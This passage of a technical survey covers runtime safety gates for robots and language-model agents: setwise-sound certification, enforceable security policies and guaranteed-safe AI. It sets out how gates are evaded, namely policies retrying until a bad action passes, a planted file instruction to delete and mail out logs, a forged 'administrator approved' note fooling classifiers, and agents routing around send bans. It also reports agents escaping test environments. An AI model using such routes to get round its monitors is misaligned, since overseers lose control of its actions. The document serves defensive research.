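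Retrying also makes the proportion of bad actions carried out depend on the policy. Suppose the gate admits every viable action and 5% of bad ones, with independent errors, and the policy retries until something passes. If half of the policy's proposals are viable, about 5% of the actions the system carries out are bad. If only one proposal in 20 is viable, about 49% are bad. A developer who measured this rate with the better policy would greatly underestimate it for the worse one.

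Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in language models that wrote programs until one passed a set of tests. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed these tests but failed a larger set of hidden tests. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of tries was often below ten. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a corresponding bound for robot planners. Over q rounds, the chance of accepting an invalid plan is at most q times the checker's rate of false acceptance. Long tasks may need many rounds because valid plans are rare, and the bound can then exceed any risk the designer will accept.

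### Certifying a whole set of actions

The remedy is to control the whole set of actions the gate would admit. The gate computes this certified set at each step, before it sees a proposal. Wan and colleagues call the gate setwise sound if the set contains no bad action, and they measure the probability, ᾱ, that it contains at least one.

A gate that tests actions one by one also has such a set, which consists of every action it would admit if tested. In the example with 50 bad actions, that set contains at least one bad action with probability 0.92. If it does, a policy that can identify such an action needs only one try to get it admitted.

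The robot that drives towards a wall shows how a gate can do better. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v. Suppose its sensor places the wall between 1.5 and 1.9 m away, and ignore the distance it covers between checks. The gate certifies every speed up to 1.7 m/s, because the robot can then stop within 1.5 m. If a policy outputs 1.8 m/s fifty times, the gate blocks it every time. The gate fails only if the true distance lies outside the sensor's range of estimates, and repeated attempts by the policy don't make that more likely.

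For a single decision, Wan and colleagues prove that the highest probability with which any policy can execute a bad action is exactly the probability that the certified set contains one. For a run of T decisions, they prove that

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η,

where ᾱ_t is an upper limit on the probability of an unsound set at step t, and η is the probability that the safety case for the backup controller fails. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the policy. Developers can replace it in the middle of a run, and the bound holds even for a policy that knows the true state, all the sensor noise so far and the contents of the certified set.

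The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, so a bad action can get through only if the set contains one. If it does, a policy that knows everything can pick it. This proves the result for a single decision. For a whole run, suppose that every certified set is sound and the backup's safety case holds. At each step, the system then either carries out a viable action or hands over to a backup that works, so it never breaks a limit. A violation therefore requires at least one certified set to be unsound or the backup's safety case to fail, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual failures.

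The result for a single decision is exact, so no gate can guarantee that every policy's risk of a bad action will be below the gate's rate of unsound sets. The bound for a whole run may be pessimistic, because a bad action is simply one that nobody can certify as safe, and the system may still avoid harm after taking it.

The sum also grows with every decision, so with an ᾱ of 0.05 per step, it reaches 1 after 20 decisions and guarantees nothing. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend counting the sensing risk once for the whole run. The gate tracks all the states it can't rule out, using a method that keeps the true state among them throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. It then certifies only actions that are viable in all of those states. If this last step is a fixed calculation with no random sampling, the probability of a violation is at most Γ + η.

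The gate has to be right about all the state variables at once. If each of 13 variables has its own 95% range and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are correct only 51% of the time.

*SafeCommit* (2026) describes a gate for software agents that admits an action only if it is safe under every possibility the gate has not ruled out. The choice among admitted actions therefore affects how useful the agent is but not whether the certificate holds.

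### What the guarantee assumes

The policy can be anything, but the rest of the system has to meet strict conditions.

- Nothing bypasses the gate. The policy must not be able to loosen the check either. If a gate skips its test whenever the policy reports high confidence, a hostile policy will always report high confidence. Letting the policy narrow the certified set is harmless.
- The backup controller works. Its safety case must hold from every situation that any policy could bring about while the certified sets were sound.
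- The gate's error limits hold for every policy. An error rate measured on one policy's runs is not enough, because another policy may take the system to places where the sensors perform worse.
- The designer knows which actions are viable in each state. Wan and colleagues take this as given, although it accounts for most of the engineering in the aircraft and drone cases.
- There is one gate. A system with separate gates on several channels would need a new analysis.

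A Simplex monitor that knows the exact state is a special case with risk η. Shields and filters based on control barrier functions are also special cases when the state is known exactly and the model is correct. The new result matters for policies that retry and for gates with imperfect sensors.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks every state the system might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them, so any policy that obeys the shield is safe. The shield needs a model that includes every possible transition, but not their probabilities. Wan and colleagues extend the idea to gates that are right only with high probability, and show what such a gate can't do.

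The rule against relying on the policy can make a gate ignore useful information in a proposal. Suppose a gate can't tell whether a drone is carrying a load, but the policy can, and it proposes sharp turns only when the drone is empty. The gate could then safely admit sharp turns. Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* that using proposals this way can make a safe choice possible where none existed before. But their certificate relies on a model of what the policy may propose in each state. If retraining leads the policy to propose sharp turns with a load, the gate will admit them and the certificate will no longer hold.

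### One certificate, seven controllers

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) tested this type of guarantee by changing the controller behind a fixed gate. The agents worked in a simulated file system, where they could read, write, delete and send files or change permissions. Harm included changing a protected directory without confirmation.

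Baheri and Wei built the gate from 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. The gate tracked four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent had confirmation. If the logs contained too few examples of an action in some state, the gate treated the action as if it would have its worst possible outcome.

Seven controllers then ran behind this gate, 150 times each. One was the scripted agent and six were versions of small language models. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the gate, each controller caused harm in between 0 and 85% of its runs. With the gate, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs. The gate's decisions depended only on the tracked facts, so the models gained nothing by repeating a blocked request. One model opened every run with a forbidden call,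 never completed the task and always stopped safely.

Baheri and Wei also built a certificate for the scripted agent alone. It correctly put that agent's risk at zero, and it blocked nothing. When they replaced the agent with an adversarial controller, harm occurred every time.

These seven controllers had no failures in 1,050 runs, which limits their average failure rate to about 0.3%. For other controllers, the guarantee depends on the proof, which requires that the four facts capture everything relevant about the past and that the list of possible results of each action is complete. A statistical test on the logs can reveal some missing facts, as it did when Baheri and Wei deliberately removed one, but it can't show that none are missing.

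### When two situations look alike

A gate can be setwise sound by admitting nothing. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how useful it can be when its sensors are poor. Take two situations and an action that is viable in one and bad in the other. Then

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

- ᾱ is the probability that the gate certifies a bad action in the situation where this one is bad.
- β is the probability that it fails to admit the action in the situation where it is viable.
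- δ measures how differently the two situations appear to the gate. It is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test of the gate's observations could show between the two probabilities of a "yes". It is 0 if the observations are indistinguishable and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

Suppose the robot is 4.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. If it drives on until the next check, it will be 3.9 m away. It needs 2 m to stop on a dry floor and 4 m on a wet one, so driving on is safe only if the floor is dry. The gate's camera can barely distinguish the two floors, so δ is 0.1. If the gate must let the robot drive on in 95% of cases on a dry floor, β is 0.05. On a wet floor, it will then wrongly let the robot drive on at least 85% of the time, since 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85. If the designer instead limits this error to 1% of cases on a wet floor, the gate can let the robot drive on in at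 most 11% of cases on a dry floor.

This is because the gate decides from its observations alone. If no test of the observations can have pass rates more than ten percentage points apart in the two situations, a gate that admits the action 95% of the time in one must admit it at least 85% of the time in the other, whatever algorithm it uses.

More observations may help. In the companion paper *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, Wan, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate that, when sensor noise follows a bell curve, two situations must be 3.29 standard deviations apart to be told apart with error rates of 5% in both directions. A δ of 0.1 corresponds to only a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaging n independent readings improves the separation by a factor of √n, so the robot would need about 170 readings. At ten a second, that takes 17 seconds, during which the robot would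 travel 34 m. If wet and dry floors look identical to the camera, no number of readings is enough.

Sensors can also be good at distinguishing two situations but useless for certifying an action. Suppose stopping distance depends on speed and the floor's slope, and the robot measures only its speed. It can easily tell a fast run down a steep slope from a slow run on the flat, but it can't certify a speed because the slope could be anything. In an example from the companion paper, the best plan for telling two situations apart devotes every reading to one quantity, which leaves no action certifiable. The best plan for certifying actions gives that quantity 63% of the readings and the other quantity the rest.

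*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) and *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) derive related limits on how well any controller can perform a task with given sensors. Designers can use such results to identify an inadequate sensor before they build anything around it.

The bound still leaves several ways to operate safely. The building's owners can keep the robot out while the floor is wet. The gate can admit only actions that are viable whether the floor is wet or dry, such as braking at 4.1 m. If no such action exists, it can hand control to a backup that engineers have proved safe in both situations. A designer may also accept some risk, but the limit is then no longer a hard boundary.

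### Filters that allow for estimation error

An ordinary safety filter based on a control barrier function treats the agent's estimated state, including its position, as the true one. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) proposed a version with an extra margin that grows with the largest possible estimation error.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined this margin with a simulated backup manoeuvre and tested it on a Segway. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a limit 2 m away and located itself by camera. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit but the real Segway crossed it. With a margin for errors of up to 0.4 m, both stayed within the limit. The team took the 0.4 m from comparisons with more accurate position measurements,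 so the guarantee holds only in places where the camera's error is no larger.

Larger errors are harder to handle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared filters on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each filter and error level. The table shows each filter's computing time per step and how often its flights were unsafe with the error parameter set to 0.1 and to 0.3.

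| Filter | Unsafe at 0.1 | Unsafe at 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.5 ms |
| Adaptive margin | 0% | 15.7% | 0.5 ms |
| Safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45 ms |
| Worst-case drift | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

The adaptive-margin filter builds on a method from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025). That method guarantees that the system stays within the original safe set only when the uncertainty is small. When the uncertainty is larger, it guarantees only that the system stays within an inflated set, which is not enough for a hard boundary.

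The filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible state comes closest to the gate that Wan and colleagues recommend. Its weakness is that it can make the drone hesitate, because no single turn is safe if the obstacle might be slightly to either side. With this filter, 2 to 3% of the drone flights ran out of time. Rober and colleagues designed the last two filters to avoid this hesitation. The worst-case-drift filter allows for the full uncertainty in how the drone moves on its own, but uses the estimated state to predict the effect of steering. Its guarantee holds only if the chosen command passes an additional check.

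The learned margin has no guarantee. Rober and colleagues trained it partly on simulated runs with one standard controller, so a different policy could lead the drone into states where the margin is too small. The margin performed well in their tests, including ten runs on a robot dog that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The dog avoided every obstacle when it used the learned margin, but hit obstacles in three of ten runs when it used the ordinary filter. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten, so the trials with the dog add little to the simulations.

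### Which shifts a sound gate tolerates

A setwise sound gate's guarantee survives any change in the policy's behaviour, whether caused by unfamiliar input, retraining or an attacker. But a new policy may lead the system into new states, and the guarantee then depends on whether the gate's error limits hold there too.

The gate can also keep a robot safe when its sensors get worse, provided that the robot's uncertainty estimates reflect the change. In fog, for example, the robot might correctly widen its range for the distance to the wall from 1.5–1.9 m to 0.5–2.9 m. The gate will then certify speeds only up to 1 m/s.

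An error that the gate's design doesn't account for is much more dangerous. If the Segway's camera were wrong by 0.6 m, a margin designed for errors of 0.4 m would be too small, and the filter would not intervene any earlier to compensate. Out-of-distribution detectors, like those proposed for taxiing aircraft, are meant to catch such cases, but they have the same limit as the gate. If the faulty images look like normal ones, δ is close to zero and no detector can reliably tell them apart.

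Like any other monitor, this gate fails when the physics change, because different actions become viable. A developer can keep the same safety case after replacing the entire policy, but may have to redo it after moving the same robot to a building with more slippery floors.

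## Which rules can be enforced on an agent's tool calls

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing tool calls, such as shell commands, database writes or messages. A gate can check each call before it runs, as Baheri and Wei's gate did in a simulated file system. Some rules are impossible for any such gate to enforce, and computer-security researchers worked out which ones long before such agents existed. They call a rule a "security policy", a term unrelated to learned policies.

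### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can repair the violation.

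"Never send data after reading this file" is a safety property. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read the file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send anything.

"Eventually tell the user the truth" is not a safety property, because an agent that has lied or kept quiet for any number of steps could still tell the truth at the next one. A monitor that stops the agent after 100 steps may cut off a run that would have obeyed the rule at step 101, but one that never stops the agent may let it run forever without telling the truth. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

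The theorem holds because a halting monitor observes one run at a time, cannot rely on what the program might do later, and must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule it can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

A monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly, because secrecy concerns more than one run. A message leaks a password if the message would have been different had the password been different. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as the ban on sending after reading, but it will also block harmless messages.

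Some safety properties also can't be enforced. The rule "Never deny a user access for more than 60 seconds" is violated at a definite moment, but halting the program can't prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory to cover such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Several halting monitors running together enforce all their rules, because stopping a program never breaks a rule that such a monitor enforces. But an aircraft's limits can conflict with each other.

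### Monitors that hold back or add actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require it to be sound, meaning that the actions it outputs always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change a run that already obeys the rule.

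An edit automaton can simulate a series of actions while holding them back, then release them all once the series becomes valid, much as a database commits a transaction. For example, a halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that a program that does anything at all must eventually write an audit record, but an edit automaton can. It holds back every action until the program writes the record, so if the program never does, none of its actions takes effect.

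Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for every "infinite renewal property", provided that a computer can check whether a finite run is valid and that doing nothing is allowed. Under such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which everything so far is valid. The automaton can release its held actions at each of these points. All safety properties are infinite renewal properties, and so are some other rules.

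"Close every resource you open" does not qualify if there are two or more resources, because a program could always open another one before closing the one already open. It would close each resource it opened, as the rule requires, but never reach a moment when all of them were closed.

An edit automaton with a reliable test for truthful reports could enforce "eventually tell the truth" by holding back all the agent's actions until it reports truthfully. But some actions don't work if the monitor holds them back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, let the program read the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. An agent that searches the web or asks a supplier for a price needs the answer before it can continue.

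### What a gate can enforce before an irreversible call

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list;
- never transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day;
- send nothing after the user revokes access.

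The gate takes as input the proposed call, the calls already carried out and any classifier scores. It then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. It must do this before the call takes effect and cannot reverse its decision later.

Ray proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate can determine whether the history so far is still acceptable. To determine this, the gate may use a fixed set of internal states, some stored values, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient. It may also use outside facts, as long as they are always correct.

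The spending rule meets both conditions. If the daily cap is £500 per recipient and a recipient has already received £420 that day, the gate allows a transfer of £80 and blocks one of £100. The gate needs one counter per recipient per day and a trusted clock.

The rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails the first condition. If the gate blocks a payment, it may interrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come, but if it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide at once. Allowing substitutions doesn't help the gate enforce more rules, although it can save some of the work that a plain block would lose.

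The general proof uses the same dilemma. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though the run could, after any finite number of steps, still be continued in a way that obeys the rule. A transparent gate must therefore allow every step, and with them the whole forbidden run.

Ray also considers whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses it, for example to find out whether the rules would ever block anything. Suppose the rules track two balances that payments raise and refunds lower, and different rules apply when a balance is zero. No program can answer the question for every such set, because two such counters can simulate any computer. A program can always answer it for rules in a more limited language, where counters only go up and each test compares one counter with a fixed number, which is enough to express spending caps and revocation.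 The gate can enforce either kind of rule while the agent runs, so a designer who chooses the richer language gives up only the guaranteed advance check.

### Limits on access and limits on meaning

The rules about spending and revocation limit access, as do rules about which files an agent may open or which network addresses it may contact. They resemble geofences because the gate compares a number or a name with a fixed limit. The rule about personal data and rules against deception and harmful advice depend on what a text means, so a gate can enforce them only with a classifier, which makes mistakes.

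Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to find the best trade-off between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a classifier gives emails the following scores.

| Score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% |
| Low | 5% | 70% |

A gate that blocks only emails with high scores misses 20% of forbidden emails and blocks 10% of harmless ones. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% and blocks 30%. To miss none, it has to block every email. A designer needs better information to improve this trade-off, because no other way of using the same scores gives a better one.

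A designer can still get a guarantee by using conformal risk control to choose the threshold from a sample of known violations. The guarantee holds on average, provided that future violations resemble those in the sample. Suppose an agent makes up to 20 calls per run, and the designer will accept a 5% chance that a run contains a violation. The gate may then miss at most 0.25% of violations. Certifying a miss rate this low requires at least 399 examples. With fewer, the only way to meet the target is to block every call.

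Ray's experiment had this problem. It used about half of its 35 forbidden requests to set each threshold, but even a 5% limit on a single decision requires 19 examples. The method therefore blocked everything for all 23 classifiers. This result reflects the sample size more than the classifiers' quality.

An attacker can also change the text that the classifier reads. Ray added a short false note that an administrator had approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 classifiers. Even a one-point increase raises the guaranteed limit for 20 calls from 5% to 25%. Access limits don't have this weakness, because a £600 transfer exceeds a £500 cap whatever text surrounds it.

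Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents may behave identically without a gate, but after a block one may give up while the other tries a different violation. Logs recorded without the gate therefore can't show how well it will work. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

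Designers can sometimes replace a rule about what a message means with a stricter rule about what the agent can access. For example, a company could forbid an agent to email outsiders once it has opened the customer database. This protects the database without a classifier, but it also blocks many harmless emails. Deception is harder to prevent this way, because an agent that can write freely to a user can also write something false. The company would have to restrict the agent to messages that someone had approved in advance.

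### How an agent differs from an aircraft

A monitor on an aircraft needs a state it can measure, a model of what each action will do, a boundary that engineers can write down, and a backup controller that can bring the aircraft to safety. It must also be impossible to bypass. How well an agent meets these requirements depends on the rule being enforced.

An aircraft's sensors measure its state with some error, but if every tool call passes through a gate, the gate can keep an exact record of some facts that rules depend on, such as which files the agent has opened and how much it has spent. Other relevant facts, such as where a request came from, are harder to observe. A request to forward a file may be legitimate if the user typed it, but an attack if it came from a web page the agent read.

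Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical calls that differed only in the source of the instruction, so a gate that receives only the call can do no better than chance. When also given the source, a small language model used as a classifier scored the unauthorised call as riskier in about 56% of pairs, and a larger one did so in about 97%.

The aircraft's monitor also has to predict motion. A monitor can enforce a rule about the tool calls themselves without predicting anything, since a transfer over the cap breaks the rule whatever happens afterwards. To enforce a rule about outcomes, such as "never take the website offline", it has to predict what a call will do. There are no equations of motion for predicting the effects of a shell command, which can start a script with thousands of effects, or of an email, whose effect depends on the person who reads it.

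Engineers can define an approved folder or a spending cap as exactly as a geofence. But most organisations write their rules in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into a form that a monitor can check. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A monitor can enforce a mistranslated rule perfectly and still allow the harm that the original rule was meant to prevent.

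Bypass is much harder to prevent when the monitored system is an agent. The F-16 filter handled only two commands, but an agent with a shell can do the same thing in many ways. If a rule forbids sending a file, the agent might upload it through a web form, copy it to a shared folder or write a program that transmits it. Schneider warns that the designer must identify every way of sending, including ones hidden deep in the system. A gate at the network connection covers more of these routes than a list of forbidden commands. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory or rules. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee report in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents have broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards.

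### When stopping is not a safe backup

In Ray's model, the gate can always safely block a call. A blocked call has no outside effect, so it can't turn an acceptable history into a forbidden one. Blocking never fails, unlike the robot's brakes, which do the same job but can fail on a wet floor.

Switching to a backup works only before the call takes effect. After an email is sent, a backup can send a correction, but the recipient may already have read the original. The last recoverable state is therefore the one just before sending. Designers can sometimes extend the time in which an action can be undone. A mail server that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes gives a monitor time to cancel them, and a system that keeps deleted files for a month can restore them. Neither measure helps if the agent needs an immediate reply from outside.

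Stopping an agent can also do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, and the gate blocks it halfway through. None of its calls broke a rule, but the staff can't find the records. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this kind of harm or the delay that a block causes.

A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem. "Never leave the records unavailable for more than five minutes" sets a time limit, like Schneider's 60-second example. The rule is broken if nobody acts in time, and a gate that can only block actions can't prevent that.

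The hospital's equivalent of an aeroplane's holding circle would be a tested script that restores the old database. Before each step, the gate would check that the script could still finish within the time limit if the agent took that step. The gate would not let the agent delete the old records until the new copy was complete and working. This is the Simplex test again, with a recoverable set of database states.

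Engineers can write such a backup script for a task they know in advance, but nobody has written one for every job a general-purpose agent might take on, from negotiating with a supplier to editing the payroll. The agent can hand over to a person, but that person has to arrive in time, understand the situation and decide correctly. Ray's results cover this handover only if the person always responds with an action that keeps the history acceptable.

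### Layered contracts or deterministic checks

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. They describe a care robot told to visit three residents' rooms. Before it sets off, a check can reject a plan to enter during rest hours. Once the robot has sensor data on the building, another check can block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A monitor that limits the arm's force or stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor can act only while the robot is moving.

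Each of these layers has a contract. If the layer's assumptions hold, its guarantee holds with a stated probability, and that guarantee supplies the assumptions of the next layer. Suppose the three guarantees hold with probabilities of 98%, 99% and 99.5%. The chance that all of them hold is then at least

0.98 + 0.99 + 0.995 − 2 = 0.965.

This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. A strong layer can't make up for a weak one, because each guards against a different danger.

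Bensalem and colleagues use probabilities because a language model may respond differently to the same instruction and because sensors are imperfect. They accept that a yes-or-no guarantee is better where possible.

The opposing view is that deterministic checks on each call are enough for rules that a designer can state exactly. Ray's first theorem strongly supports this view. A gate that enforces a spending cap blocks every excessive transfer, however random the language model's output, because the gate examines only the call. Replacing that check with a contract that holds 99% of the time would weaken enforcement. Ray does not extend this argument to rules that depend on a fallible classifier.

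The two positions mostly concern different rules. Bensalem and colleagues are right that some checks must wait until after planning, since a check on the robot's plan can't detect furniture moved afterward. But "structurally required" is a stronger claim than their argument supports, because they allow that one component could make all three checks at the right times, and they count that component as containing the three layers. The third layer would also have little to check in an agent that only edits files and makes payments, since such an agent has no moving parts.

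Developers who use the contracts must also estimate the probabilities again whenever they change the language model, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a gate that meets Wan and colleagues' conditions keeps its bound. The probabilities are hard to estimate because each step in an agent's run depends on earlier ones, so the usual statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem. Deterministic checks are therefore the better choice for exact limits on access. Limits on meaning and physical safety still involve probabilities, which nobody can yet estimate reliably for a whole layered system.

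### Extending the method with world models

Enforcing a rule about outcomes requires predicting what an action will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. In the F-16 filter, the equations of motion serve as the world model and the geofence as the specification.

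The proposal ranks world models by the safety they would provide. The lowest level has no explicit model, followed by a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher levels use models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, and then models proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model because its rules hold in every possible world. A spending cap on an agent's own calls comes close to this level, which helps explain why it is much easier to enforce than a rule about consequences.

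The main argument for the approach is that a proof covers every case in the formal model, while testing can't rule out failures the testers didn't find. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day.

Engineers have built suitable models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that this may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people, the economy or sensitive ecosystems. AI would then have to write the model or learn it from data, and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. One proposed remedy is to keep many candidate models, weighted by how well they explain the data, so that their disagreements reveal uncertainty. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so the method depends on approximations. The proposal also advises designers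 to expect distribution shift, because powerful AI will create new situations.

Critics doubt that the guarantees would mean much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, lists these as the two most substantive critiques.

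The critics' objection applies to every monitor that relies on a model, including the robot's monitor on the wet floor. It is weaker when engineers can measure the model's errors and add a margin, as they can after the F-16's load-factor overshoots. Nobody knows how to set such a margin for a model of how thousands of customers will react to an email, so the objection is much stronger for general-purpose agents than for aircraft or power grids.

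Zheng and colleagues propose a more modest use of world models in robots and vehicles. A language model or similar system helps describe the scene as a set of objects and relations that other software can check. A Simplex monitor supervises the controller. They advise against treating the description as certain. A component that can't classify its input should report "unknown" so that the monitor can respond cautiously.

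ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on guaranteed safe AI since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

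ARIA's programme has since cancelled its project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current director, Ammann, writes that the programme has moved the £18 million set aside for this work to mathematical tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

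The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where it aims to use AI to produce software with machine-checked proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a possible later application, for example in energy and transport. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
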